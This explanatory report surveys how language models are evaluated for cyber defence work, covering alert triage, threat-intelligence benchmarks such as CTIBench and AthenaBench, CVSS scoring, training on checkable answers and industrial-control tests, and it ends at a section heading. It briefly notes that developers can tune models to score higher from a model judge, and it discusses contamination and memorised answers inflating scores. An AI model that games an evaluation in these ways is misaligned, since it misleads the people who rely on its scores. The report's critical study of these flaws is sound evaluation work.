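# Public evaluations of language models for cyber defence, and the problem of closed security benchmarks

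## What security analysts do and how a language model is tested on it

Cyber defence is the work of noticing attacks on an organisation's computers, finding out what the attackers did, and stopping them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read activity logs, write database queries and summarise reports, so security teams and AI developers want to know how much of this work a model can do reliably. Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Anyone can rerun a benchmark if its owner releases the whole test, but some owners publish scores and keep the data private, so readers have to trust the results.

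### One suspicious login

In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) monitors systems for attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains several of the field's shared catalogues, describes the SOC in *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. It adds that most organisations produce more data than a SOC can process. Much of an analyst's work follows from being unable to examine it all.

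Suppose a payroll clerk signs in from Lyon, and forty minutes later the same account signs in from Singapore. Each sign-in leaves a record of the time, IP address, device, browser and application, and of whether the second login factor (a code or a phone prompt) succeeded. Such records from an organisation's computers, accounts and networks are called telemetry. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the telemetry, raises alerts and lets analysts search the records.

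The alert here comes from a rule for "impossible travel", which flags two logins from places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time available. MITRE's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms* (2025) sets out rules like this one but leaves each organisation to choose the thresholds, such as the number of failed second-factor attempts that triggers an alert or the hours that count as normal for a given kind of login. The same telemetry can therefore produce many more alerts at one company than at another.

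An analyst now has to decide whether to close the alert or pass it on for deeper investigation, which is called alert triage. CyberDefenders' *Alert Triage Process* describes a tiered arrangement in which junior analysts close false alarms, pass on real attacks and flag doubtful cases, and a second tier investigates whatever they pass on. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risky logins suggests checking whether the company has registered the device and whether the clerk normally uses this application, browser and address. It also suggests checking whether the clerk is travelling, or whether the Singapore address belongs to the company's own VPN, an encrypted link that can make a user in Lyon appear to be elsewhere. The analyst can also ask the clerk, although Microsoft warns that an attacker may control the clerk's email and chat too.

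Microsoft's guide sorts alerts into three outcomes. A true positive is a real compromise. A false positive is a mistaken detection. A benign positive is a correct detection of unusual but harmless activity, such as a penetration test the company ordered. Benchmarks that label alerts only as malicious or harmless don't distinguish between a faulty detection rule and one that correctly flagged harmless activity.

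If a clerk's account is logged in from Singapore while the clerk is at home and knows nothing about it, the security operations centre (SOC) has an incident. Incident investigation means reconstructing from telemetry what the attacker did, where and when. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, tells investigators to establish the sequence of events, the systems involved in each, and the root cause. Microsoft's *Token theft playbook* tells those investigating a stolen login to look for newly registered devices, added second-factor methods and changed credentials, any of which could let the attacker back in after a password reset. NIST also tells investigators to search machines that nobody has reported as affected, because a superficial search can miss an attacker who is still active on them.

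A severity rating determines how soon the incident gets attention. NIST advises against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggests weighing the importance of the affected systems, the data involved, how far the attack has progressed and how hard recovery would be. It considers judging an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of the work. The analyst then writes a summary with the findings, the next steps and the indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an address or a file fingerprint that can reveal the same attacker elsewhere. The response in this case is fairly simple and involves resetting the password, ending the open sessions and perhaps blocking the account. NIST notes that shutting the attacker out immediately also ends the chance to watch what they are after.

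Mistakes early in this sequence are hard to recover from. An alert that someone wrongly closes at triage never reaches an investigator.

Analysts use cyber threat intelligence (CTI) at nearly every step. CTI is knowledge from outside the organisation about attackers, their methods and the flaws they exploit, and it often comes in written reports. A list of addresses that a criminal group uses can sharpen the detection rule. A report that the group tends to register its own phone as a second factor gives the investigator something to search for next. According to MITRE's SOC guide, CTI becomes useful only when combined with knowledge of the organisation's own systems and business. A model trained on every public threat report would still lack that internal knowledge.

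### Why industrial plants need different knowledge

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers that runs a facility such as a substation, pipeline or factory. Attackers misuse accounts there too, but the signs are different. The ICS rule in MITRE's *Detection of Valid Accounts* (2025) raises an alert only when a login breaks the site's policy on approved accounts, source machines and network zones, and there is other evidence of misuse, such as access to a protected industrial device. To apply the rule, an analyst has to know which workstation is allowed to communicate with which controller.

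The vocabulary is different too. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE launches ATT&CK v18, expands ICS framework with new Asset objects* reports that MITRE added a field linking each sector's own terms to similar equipment, because differing names made it hard to refer to a device consistently. The response also carries different risks, since disconnecting the workstation from which operators watch a pipeline may be dangerous, while disconnecting a payroll clerk's laptop loses an afternoon's work.

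### The shared catalogues

Security people label attacks and flaws with public identifiers, and many benchmark questions consist of supplying the right one.

MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve) and techniques (how they do it). The Singapore login is technique T1078. Its entry, MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), covers attackers who use real credentials to get in, stay in, gain higher privileges or avoid detection. The industrial counterpart is T0859. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), as of October 2026 the catalogue holds 227 techniques for ordinary company networks and a separate set of 78 for industrial systems, and the latest release adds campaigns against US water utilities. Releases can also revoke or retire entries, so an answer key built on one version can become outdated.

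A CVE number identifies a single software flaw. CVE-2025-5777 is a flaw in NetScaler, a Citrix product that companies use as a gateway for remote staff. An attacker can send the gateway malformed requests to extract valid session tokens, which keep users signed in, as the security company Wiz explains in *CVE-2025-5777*. The attacker then needs no password, so this flaw could explain a case like the clerk's. The US government's cybersecurity agency listed the flaw on 10 July 2025 and set a deadline of the next day for dealing with it, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-5777* record (2025).

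CWE is the catalogue of types of weakness. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-5777* (2025), lists the NetScaler flaw under CWE-125, "Out-of-bounds Read", which means that a program reads past the end of the memory it should be using. Thousands of unrelated flaws can share one CWE number.

CVSS scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using a short string of ratings called a vector. *CVE-2025-5777*, a third-party copy of the database entry for the NetScaler flaw, gives a version 3.1 vector of eight ratings, each written as a short code.

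PentesterLab's *Security Glossary* explains the codes. An attacker can exploit the flaw over the network (AV:N), with low complexity (AC:L), without privileges (PR:N) and without help from a user (UI:N). The harm stays within the same scope (S:U). The impact on confidentiality is high (C:H), but there is no impact on integrity or availability (I:N, A:N). These ratings give a score of 7.5, or "High". A flaw with the same first five ratings but high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability would score 9.8.

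Wiz, however, lists the NetScaler flaw at 9.3 ("Critical") under the newer CVSS version 4.0. A benchmark question about severity therefore has no single right answer unless it specifies the version. Using these scores as an answer key has other problems. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that the database assumes the worst and assigns a 10 when a vendor withholds all details. Critics also complained that version 3.1 represented human safety and industrial systems poorly. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reported that version 4.0 adds an optional safety rating.

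### What a benchmark consists of

In a test item based on the clerk's case, the task is a set of sign-in records and a question, such as which address the attacker first got in from. The answer key holds the correct address. The prompt is the wording the model receives, including any instructions on how to reply. The harness is the software that gives the model the task and any tools, then collects and scores its answers. The scoring rule determines whether the address alone is enough, whether a wrong time loses marks, and whether partial progress earns credit. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

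Test makers may take answer keys from the public catalogues, pay experts to write them, or stage an attack and record what they did. A company may also use its own records. GreyNoise, which collects attack traffic from across the internet, checks models against data it has labelled for its customers. If the key has an error, a right answer may be marked wrong, and only someone who can see the key will notice.

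Multiple choice is the cheapest format and the easiest to score. *CyberCertBench* (2026), a test built on professional certification exams, calls the format measurable and scalable. Multiple-choice scores need to be compared with the score expected from guessing. With four options and one right answer, guessing gets 25% on average. If one or more of five options may be correct and only an exact match counts, there are 31 possible answers and guessing gets about 3%. A score of 40% is therefore a far better result on the second kind of test than on the first.

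*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a critique from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, discusses what this format leaves out. The hard parts of work in a security operations centre (SOC) are asking the right question and picking out the relevant evidence, and in these tests someone has already done both for the model.

In a free-text test the model writes its own answer, which is closer to writing an incident summary. Two correct summaries may have almost no sentences in common, so test makers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answer. SentinelLABS points out that the judge often comes from the same company as the model under test, and that a developer who knows the judge's instructions can tune a model to get higher scores from it.

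The third format uses an agent, a language model that works in steps with tools. The agent might get access to a database of logs, write a query, read the result and decide what to look up next, until it gives an answer. The harness matters a great deal here because it determines how many steps the agent may take and which tools it has. SentinelLABS still finds that such tests score answers to questions and do not measure how long a team takes to detect or contain an attack. It based that judgement on four benchmarks, only one of which had an agent searching logs.

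Any test format can be contaminated, meaning that the tasks or answers appear in a model's training data or search results. The risk is high in cyber defence because many questions draw on public catalogues and well-known reports.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. A model passes 30 alerts to investigators: 15 attacks and 15 harmless alerts. It closes the remaining 970, including the other 5 attacks.

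| Measure | How to work it out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts ÷ all alerts | 980 ÷ 1,000 = 98% |
| Precision | Attacks passed on ÷ all alerts passed on | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% |
| Recall | Attacks passed on ÷ all attacks | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| False-negative rate | Attacks closed ÷ all attacks | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.60 |

A program that closed every alert unread would also reach 98% accuracy, since 980 of the 1,000 are harmless, but its recall would be zero. Its F1 would be zero too, because F1 falls to zero when either precision or recall does. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a SOC may not, because an unnecessary investigation wastes an hour, while a missed attack can go on for months.

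Precision also depends on how many of the alerts are attacks. If 200 of the 1,000 alerts were attacks, and the model caught the same share of attacks and raised false alarms on the same share of harmless alerts, its precision would rise from 50% to above 90%. A model tested on a set rich in attacks will therefore show higher precision than it would on a real queue. For reasons like this, the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) presents its table of best results for reference within each benchmark, not for ranking across benchmarks.

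### Degrees of openness

In a fully open benchmark, the owner releases the tasks, answer key and scoring code. Outsiders can rerun the test, try a new model on it and find mistakes in the key. But the answers may end up in the next model's training data.

Some benchmark owners publish most of the tasks and keep the rest secret as a held-out test, so that models cannot have trained on it. Outsiders can study the public tasks but depend on the owner to run the held-out test. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the held-out test has probably memorised some of the public ones.

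The owner of a closed benchmark keeps its tasks or data private, even if the scores are public. Readers may get a ranking, a description of the method and one or two sample tasks, but they cannot check whether the answer key is right or whether the tasks resemble their own work. Companies also run private tests that they never mention, so outsiders can neither learn from them nor count them.

### Why attack has had more tests

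When GreyNoise launched its own defensive benchmark in November 2026, it wrote that most public cyber benchmarks concern offensive tasks and that few measure whether a model can help defenders write detection rules or investigate attacks. GreyNoise has a product to promote, but academic papers describe a similar pattern. *CyberCertBench* calls recent work on agents "often offensive". *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which introduces a test of incident analysis, finds that threat-intelligence benchmarks mostly set static, single-step tasks, while the multi-step frameworks it reviews largely concern attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute published research on agents in realistic attack scenarios before it considered, in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, how the same abilities could help defenders.

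Convenience is probably part of the reason evaluations have focused on attack more than defence. Many attack tests borrow the format of capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden string, so scoring only requires checking whether the model found the string. A defensive test needs believable telemetry, enough harmless activity to hide the attack in, and an answer key for events that people may reasonably interpret differently. Governments have also had a pressing interest in what models might do for criminals, and SentinelLABS sees that interest reflected in the choice of risks in a Meta benchmark it reviewed.

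*SecRespond* (2026), a test of incident response, lists other defensive tests that cover security knowledge, malware and threat reports, patch writing and log investigation. These tests leave gaps, and the many results from attack tests do little to fill them. An attacking agent can try ten routes and needs only one to work, and it usually finds out at once whether it has succeeded. An analyst judges hundreds of events, nearly all harmless, and gets no signal after closing the wrong one. A security team therefore can't use a high score for breaking into systems to estimate how often the same model would wrongly close an alert.

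## Question sets on cyber threat intelligence

Public catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK and the National Vulnerability Database already pair descriptions of attacks and flaws with official identifiers. A test maker can show a model the description and ask for the identifier, and can therefore write and mark thousands of questions with little effort. Several widely used tests of cyber threat intelligence (CTI) work this way. They cover the reading and labelling in an analyst's job, but none involves searching an organisation's own telemetry.

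### CTIBench's five tasks

The usual starting point is the question set that Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CTIBench*. The team, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on five tasks.

The knowledge task has 2,500 multiple-choice questions with four options each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of them from web pages, mainly MITRE's ATT&CK entries (1,578 questions) and the CWE catalogue (750). Annotators checked the questions against the source pages, removed those with more than one right option and corrected wrong answer keys. Many questions test memory for details that an analyst would look up. For example, all five models missed a question about how Clop, a strain of ransomware, avoids detection in a sandbox, an isolated machine where defenders run suspicious files. The keyed answer is that it uses the sleep command.

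In root-cause mapping, the model identifies a flaw's CWE type from its description, choosing from more than 900 types. The 1,000 flaws all date from 2024, and an answer is correct only if it gives the exact CWE number. The paper illustrates the task with a flaw in the program BubbleUPnP. The description names an "XML External Entity" attack and then lists three possible consequences. MITRE's guidance is to ignore the consequences and search the catalogue for the name of the attack, which leads to CWE-611.

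The severity task uses another 1,000 flaw descriptions from 2024. The model has to produce each flaw's CVSS version 3.1 vector.

For technique extraction, the model reads a description of malware and lists every ATT&CK technique in it. One description concerns Janicab, a Mac trojan that recorded audio, took screenshots, scheduled a job to keep itself running and used a valid Apple developer ID to get past security checks. Each of those four behaviours has its own identifier. The prompt includes the full list of techniques, so the model has to recognise the behaviours but not remember their identifiers. The task has 60 descriptions and is scored by F1.

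The last task is attribution, which means naming the group behind an attack. The team took 50 reports from security companies and blanked out the names of the attackers and their campaigns. Companies often use different names for the same group, so the scoring program uses lists of aliases. When the answer key listed Chrysene and ChatGPT-4 answered OilRig, another name for the same Iranian group, the answer counted as correct. A looser category, "plausible", gives credit for a related group, such as APT35 in place of MuddyWater.

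In 2024 ChatGPT-4 led or tied on every task except severity. It got 71% of the knowledge questions and 72% of the CWE types right, had an F1 of 0.64 on techniques, and correctly attributed 52% of the reports (86% with plausible answers included). Gemini 1.5 predicted severity most accurately. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, got 61% of the knowledge questions right but had an F1 of only 0.16 on techniques, so its multiple-choice score was a poor predictor of how badly it would do when it had to read a text and find the labels itself.

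Alam and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorised the answers. Four of the five models did slightly worse on flaws from 2021, which they could have seen in training, than on flaws from 2024, so memory doesn't seem to have helped there. On attribution, ChatGPT-4 was right about 18 of the 31 reports from before its training cutoff (58%) and 8 of the 19 later ones (42%), but three more correct answers on the later reports would have closed the gap.

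### Scoring a severity prediction

CTIBench uses a separate measure for the severity task because a vector can be slightly or badly wrong. It converts the model's vector and the official vector into scores and takes the absolute difference.

One item comes from AthenaBench, the successor to CTIBench. It describes a flaw in AutoGPT, a program for building AI agents, that lets an attacker run commands by giving a malicious name to a branch of code. The official vector has the same first five ratings as the NetScaler flaw, including PR:N (no privileges needed), but the impact is high on integrity and availability as well as on confidentiality. CVSS gives each rating a weight and combines the weights in two parts:

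- Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8.

Suppose a model decides that the attacker needs an ordinary user account and answers PR:L instead of PR:N. One weight of 0.85 becomes 0.62, the first part drops to 2.84, and the total rounds up to 8.8. The absolute deviation is |8.8 − 9.8| = 1.0. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average of these differences over all items, as in this example with three flaws and invented answers:

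| Flaw | True score | Model's mistake | Model's score | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 9.8 | Privileges "low", not "none" | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| A flaw that only a logged-in local user can exploit | 7.8 | Treats it as open to anyone on the network | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| NetScaler (CVE-2025-5777) | 7.5 | High impact on availability, not confidentiality | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Mean | | | | 1.0 |

The NetScaler answer earns a perfect mark even though it is wrong. The flaw leaks session tokens, but the model described one that takes the gateway offline. CVSS weights the three kinds of impact equally, so the two vectors produce the same score. A low MAD therefore shows that a model's scores are about right, but not that the model understood the flaws.

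The 2024 models were off by an average of between 1.09 points (Gemini 1.5) and 1.91 points (Llama 3 8B). In the AutoGPT example, an error of one point moves the flaw from "Critical" to "High", and a company may set its patching deadlines by those labels. All five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it. They were fairly good at judging the route of the attack and whether a user has to do something, but worse at judging the privileges an attacker needs and the effect on confidentiality and integrity. Alam and colleagues attribute this partly to the descriptions, which often leave those details out. If so, no model could get a perfect score from the text alone.

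### AthenaBench and fresher questions

CTIBench's questions don't change, so each new generation of models is more likely to have trained on them. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this with a program that builds the test from live sources. The program downloads every flaw published in the National Vulnerability Database between two dates. For root-cause mapping, it keeps the flaws that have exactly one CWE type and drops duplicates and very short descriptions. It also collects the ATT&CK techniques that MITRE created or changed between two dates. Anyone can generate a newer test by moving the dates forward.

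Selecting recent entries works better for flaws than for techniques. A flaw published last month is new to any model trained before then, but a technique from 2017 counts as recent if MITRE has just edited its entry. A person also needs to check each attribution item for clues, since an automatic rewrite might remove a group's name but leave in "the Russian GRU hacking group".

The published version uses flaws from January to July 2025 and techniques from January 2024 to July 2025. It keeps the five CTIBench tasks in larger and altered form and adds a sixth, recommending mitigations. The team tested twelve models, three of which appear here with their scores in per cent:

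| Task | Items | What the model supplies | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3,000 | One of five options | 92.0 | 89.1 | 81.4 |
| Severity | 2,000 | A CVSS 3.1 vector | 85.4 | 85.4 | 70.1 |
| Technique extraction | 500 | One ATT&CK technique | 76.0 | 76.2 | 30.4 |
| Root-cause mapping | 2,000 | One CWE type | 71.6 | 71.2 | 60.0 |
| Attribution | 100 | The name of the group | 39.0 | 31.0 | 26.0 |
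| Mitigation | 500 | A set of ATT&CK mitigations | 32.6 | 28.4 | 11.1 |
| Combined | | | 66.1 | 63.6 | 46.5 |

The combined score is a plain average of the six tasks, so one attribution item affects it as much as 30 knowledge questions.

The severity percentages make the models look more accurate than they are. AthenaBench converts the MAD into a percentage with the formula 1 − MAD ÷ 7.7, where 7.7 is the distance between the lowest true score in the data (2.3) and the highest (10). A MAD of 1.0 becomes 87%. A program that gave every flaw a score of 6.15, the midpoint of that range, would be off by at most 3.85 and so would get at least 50%. GPT-5's 85.4% means it was off by about 1.1 points on average, roughly the same as Gemini 1.5 on CTIBench's flaws a year earlier.

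GPT-5 wrote the test's knowledge questions, attack scenarios and anonymised attribution profiles. The team checked the knowledge questions by having GPT-5 and Gemini Pro answer all 3,879 candidates. People then reviewed those that either model got wrong, removing 279 and correcting 126. If both models agreed with a wrong answer key, nobody would have reviewed the question. *AthenaBench* acknowledges that GPT-5 may have a modest advantage.

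The sample knowledge question also suggests that some items are easier than they look. It describes malware called Konni, which changes a Windows component named ComSysApp, and asks for the best way to contain the malware. The right answer is to disable and audit ComSysApp. It is the only one of the five options that mentions ComSysApp, so a reader who had never heard of Konni could pick it.

Technique extraction separated the models most clearly. Each AthenaBench scenario contains a single technique, and GPT-5 rewrote MITRE's description of it as a short story so that models can't answer by matching phrases. In one scenario, whose answer is T1562, an attacker disables a server's protection software, excludes a folder from its scans, and turns off event logging. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right technique about three-quarters of the time, Llama 3.3 70B less than a third of the time,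 and Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, about one time in eighteen.

The mitigation task was hard for every model. ATT&CK lists recommended defences for each technique, and the model has to reproduce that list from a description of the attack. In one scenario, an attacker uses the Windows task scheduler to run a malicious program, and the answer key contains four mitigations. If a model names three mitigations and two of them are in the key, its precision is 2 ÷ 3, its recall is 2 ÷ 4 and its F1 is 0.57.

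A low score here doesn't always mean bad advice. In another scenario, an intruder connects a small remote-control device between an office computer and its keyboard and screen. GPT-5 recommended segmenting the network so nobody could reach the device, but the answer key lists "Limit Hardware Installation". A company could sensibly do both, but only MITRE's choice is marked correct. The task measures agreement with MITRE's table, and an analyst might disagree with the table for good reasons.

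GPT-5 gave the keyed answer to that question once it could search the web and found the ATT&CK page containing it. Across the whole task, searching raised its F1 from 32.6% to 51.9%. Attribution rose from 39% to 63%, and technique extraction by less than four points. The paper's attribution example helps explain the jump. The profile hides the group's name, APT41, but names three of its malware families, and searching for those could lead straight to reports about the group. Analysts search in the same way, so the higher figures are arguably closer to what a model could do at work. They also show that much of what the closed-book test measures is memory. *CTIConnect* (2025), a benchmark that lets models retrieve documents, similarly criticises CTIBench for relying only on what the models already knew.

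### CyberMetric, SecBench and SEvenLLM

CyberMetric (2024) has 10,000 four-option questions about general cybersecurity, according to Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), who use it in *Minerva*, a study of how to train models for CTI. Developers often run a subset of 500 questions. Small models already do well on it. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, measured 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for the 70B version. The 8B model gets less than 7% on AthenaBench's mitigation task, so a good CyberMetric score is weak evidence of skill at the harder parts of CTI.

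SecBench (2024) is larger, with 47,910 multiple-choice and short-answer questions, but its makers released only a small part of them. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, scored models on the 661 public multiple-choice questions in English. They also had four language models sort the questions in eight security benchmarks into those that test knowledge and those that need analysis. More than 95% of the questions in both SecBench and CyberMetric fell into the knowledge group.

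SEvenLLM (2024) is closer to the reading that CTI analysts do. In its bilingual tasks, which are based on security incidents, the model identifies entities and the relations between them or writes a summary. It also comes with a matching training set. *CTIBench* criticises SEvenLLM for lacking practical problem-solving. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tries to address this by rewriting multiple-choice questions from SEvenLLM and CTIBench as threat-hunting scenarios, for example by giving the model a suspicious log entry and asking which technique it indicates.

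The topics in these sets don't match the work of a security operations centre very well. Weerawardhena and colleagues, who build security models at Cisco, sorted the questions in several common benchmarks by subject. They found that application security was heavily overrepresented, especially in CTIBench, where two of the tasks are entirely about software flaws. Security operations, the subject closest to judging alerts and investigating incidents, was underrepresented.

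### Training on checkable answers

Questions that a program can mark can also be used to train a model. Alam and colleagues built *Minerva* around this idea, with 32,000 training questions in 16 tasks. The questions come from ATT&CK, the National Vulnerability Database and public collections of detection rules. Some ask for the CWE type of a flaw, others for the technique that a detection rule is meant to catch or the mitigations for an attack.

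The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each question the model writes eight answers, and a program gives each one a reward between 0 and 1. An exact CWE number earns 1, a partly correct set of mitigations earns something in between, and a CVSS vector earns more the closer its score is to the true one. The training algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

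advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers get a positive advantage and the wrong ones a negative one, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often with labels that rarely appear in public text.

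*Minerva* adds a step for questions where none of the model's eight answers gets full marks. A slowly updated copy of the model is given the correct label and writes a short explanation of why it is right. Filters discard explanations that are weak or reveal that the answer was provided. The model then trains on the original question and the surviving explanation, as though it had worked out the answer by itself. The team leaves severity questions out of this step because almost every CVSS answer already earns partial credit.

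The researchers trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. The average score rose by 15.8 percentage points, and the extra step accounted for 4.3 of those. The gains were much larger on tasks that resembled the training tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 37.1% to 61.7% on the four AthenaBench tasks that match them, and from 54.4% to 59.5% on the other eight benchmarks. The model gained only one point on CyberMetric.

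The most striking result is on mitigations, where the same 8B model rose from 6.7% to 42.1%. GPT-5, a far more capable model, had scored 32.6% on this task in *AthenaBench*, though with a different harness. The small model's training used the same ATT&CK table of techniques and mitigations that supplies the test's answer key, although the scenarios were worded differently. This training is useful to a team that needs ATT&CK labels and wants to run a cheap model on its own machines, but the result doesn't show that the small model is better than GPT-5 at deciding how to defend a network.

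Some of the improvement also comes from writing answers in the required format. Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.8% on severity before training and 77.1% after. Even carelessly chosen valid vectors would normally score far higher than 2.8%, so the scoring program probably could not parse most of the model's answers before training.

*Minerva* takes some care to keep training and test questions apart. The flaws in its training set date from before 2025, while those in AthenaBench are mainly from 2025, and five of the 12 benchmarks supplied no training tasks. The separation is incomplete because the team used a public sample of AthenaBench to choose which version of each model to keep, and 900 questions in that sample also appear in the final tests. The paper includes a separate analysis that excludes those questions.

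Other developers have trained on CTIBench more directly. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched several public training sets for benchmark questions and found that one, Primus-Reasoning, contained exact matches for 83% of the root-cause questions and 83% of the severity questions. Its makers had disclosed that they built it from CTIBench tasks. Two general-purpose training sets, Tülu 3 and Alpaca, contained no exact matches. A high CTIBench score from a specialised security model is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says what the model was trained on. Results on tasks outside the training set are more informative, and in *Minerva* the gains on those tasks are smaller.

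### Scores of newer models

The most recent scores come from Berriche and colleagues, who ran ten models on these benchmarks in 2026. They ran each test as released and then again with a common harness, because faults in the original scoring could change a model's result drastically. The figures below for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the common harness. The earlier figures are those *CTIBench* and *AthenaBench* originally reported for ChatGPT-4 and GPT-5, so small differences between the columns mean little. All figures are percentages except where marked.

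| Test and task | Earlier result | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric (500 questions) | – | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| SecBench (661 questions) | – | 87.7 | 89.7 |
| AthenaBench knowledge | 92.0 (GPT-5) | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| CTIBench knowledge | 71.0 (ChatGPT-4) | 78.5 | 84.1 |
| AthenaBench root cause | 71.6 (GPT-5) | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| CTIBench root cause | 72.0 (ChatGPT-4) | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| AthenaBench severity | 85.4 (GPT-5) | 85.7 | 88.7 |
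| CTIBench severity, points off (lower is better) | 1.31 (ChatGPT-4) | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| AthenaBench technique | 76.0 (GPT-5) | 66.4 | 79.2 |
| AthenaBench mitigation | 32.6 (GPT-5) | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| AthenaBench attribution | 39.0 (GPT-5) | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| CTIBench attribution | 52.0 (ChatGPT-4) | 70.0 | 82.0 |

The 2024 results for CTIBench's technique task included credit for partly correct lists, so they cannot be compared with those of Berriche and colleagues, who mark each list as either right or wrong. Since a description contains between six and seven techniques on average, GPT-5.4 gets only 5% under their marking.

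OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the gaps that remain in this table may already be smaller.

Leading models score close to the maximum on CyberMetric and on AthenaBench's knowledge questions. A model that scores 96% on 500 questions has missed about 20, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. The top scores on SecBench are nearly as close together, with Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.6 within two points of each other and their margins of error overlapping. These tests can still show that a model lacks basic security knowledge, but a buyer can't use them to determine which of the leading models knows more.

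Scores on root-cause mapping, by contrast, have stalled well below 100%. ChatGPT-4 got 72% on CTIBench in 2024, and two years later Sonnet 4.6 gets 75%, although it is much better at the knowledge questions. The most likely explanation is that many descriptions fit more than one CWE type, but the answer key lists only the one in the database. RedSage-Qwen3, a specialised model with just 8 billion parameters, gets 76% on the same questions but only 68% on AthenaBench's newer flaws, where Sonnet 4.6 gets 74%. The small model may have learned the database's labelling patterns, or some of the answers themselves, from older records, which would explain the drop. Severity prediction scores are still improving, but they may have a similar limit because the descriptions leave out details that the official score depends on.

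The mitigation scores have risen the most since 2025. Sonnet 4.6 scores 60% without web search, which is more than GPT-5 scored with it. The test can't show whether Sonnet 4.6 reasons better about defences or has just memorised more of MITRE's table.

Attribution is the hardest result to interpret. Sonnet 4.6 names the right group for 82% of CTIBench's reports but only 42% of AthenaBench's, even though the common harness accepts aliases in both. CTIBench uses the original text of published reports with the names blanked out, and a model trained on those reports may recognise them. AthenaBench rewrites its reports as lists of facts, which removes the familiar wording. If recognition explains most of the difference, the lower figure is the better guide to how a model would do with a new attack. However, AthenaBench's attribution test uses only 100 reports, so GPT-5.4's apparent nine-point drop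 from GPT-5 could easily be chance.

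## Tests for industrial control systems

Three public benchmarks deal at least partly with factories, pipelines or power grids. They use professional exams, a simulated electrical substation, and questions about industrial threats. CTIBench and its successors were not designed around these settings.

### What differs from office computing

In a substation, devices called relays measure the current on a power line and open a circuit breaker when the current gets too high. The relays in a digital substation communicate over a network, using protocols from a standard called IEC 61850. Sampled Values (SV) streams the measurements, GOOSE carries urgent signals such as an order to open a breaker, and MMS lets engineers read and change a relay's settings. An analyst who has only worked with login records and web traffic may never have seen these protocols.

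Mistakes are also harder to notice and more harmful. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) point out in *CritBench* that office systems usually return detailed error messages, which an agent can use to correct itself. The industrial tools in their tests sometimes returned unfamiliar binary data or failed silently, and several models then repeated the same steps. An attack on a substation can black out a region or destroy a transformer, so grid operators put availability and physical safety ahead of confidentiality. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners abroad, lists bypassed safety processes among the dangers that AI can add.

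Industrial equipment can stay in service for decades. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many plants still use, has no built-in way to check who sent a command. Operators often can't install a security update until the next planned shutdown.

Public data are scarce. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, reviewed 18 earlier studies and found 83 public datasets, of which only 13 come from real operations. They classify nine of those 13 as recordings of Internet of Things devices. The other four, from energy-management and building systems, have no attack labels, so the collection contains no labelled attack on a working plant. Only seven datasets follow an attack through several stages, and none includes evidence from the sensors and actuators that touch the physical process. These gaps exist because plants are safety-critical, their data are proprietary,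 and attacks are difficult to record as they happen. Test makers mostly rely on public catalogues, exam questions and laboratory equipment instead.

### SECURE's six task sets

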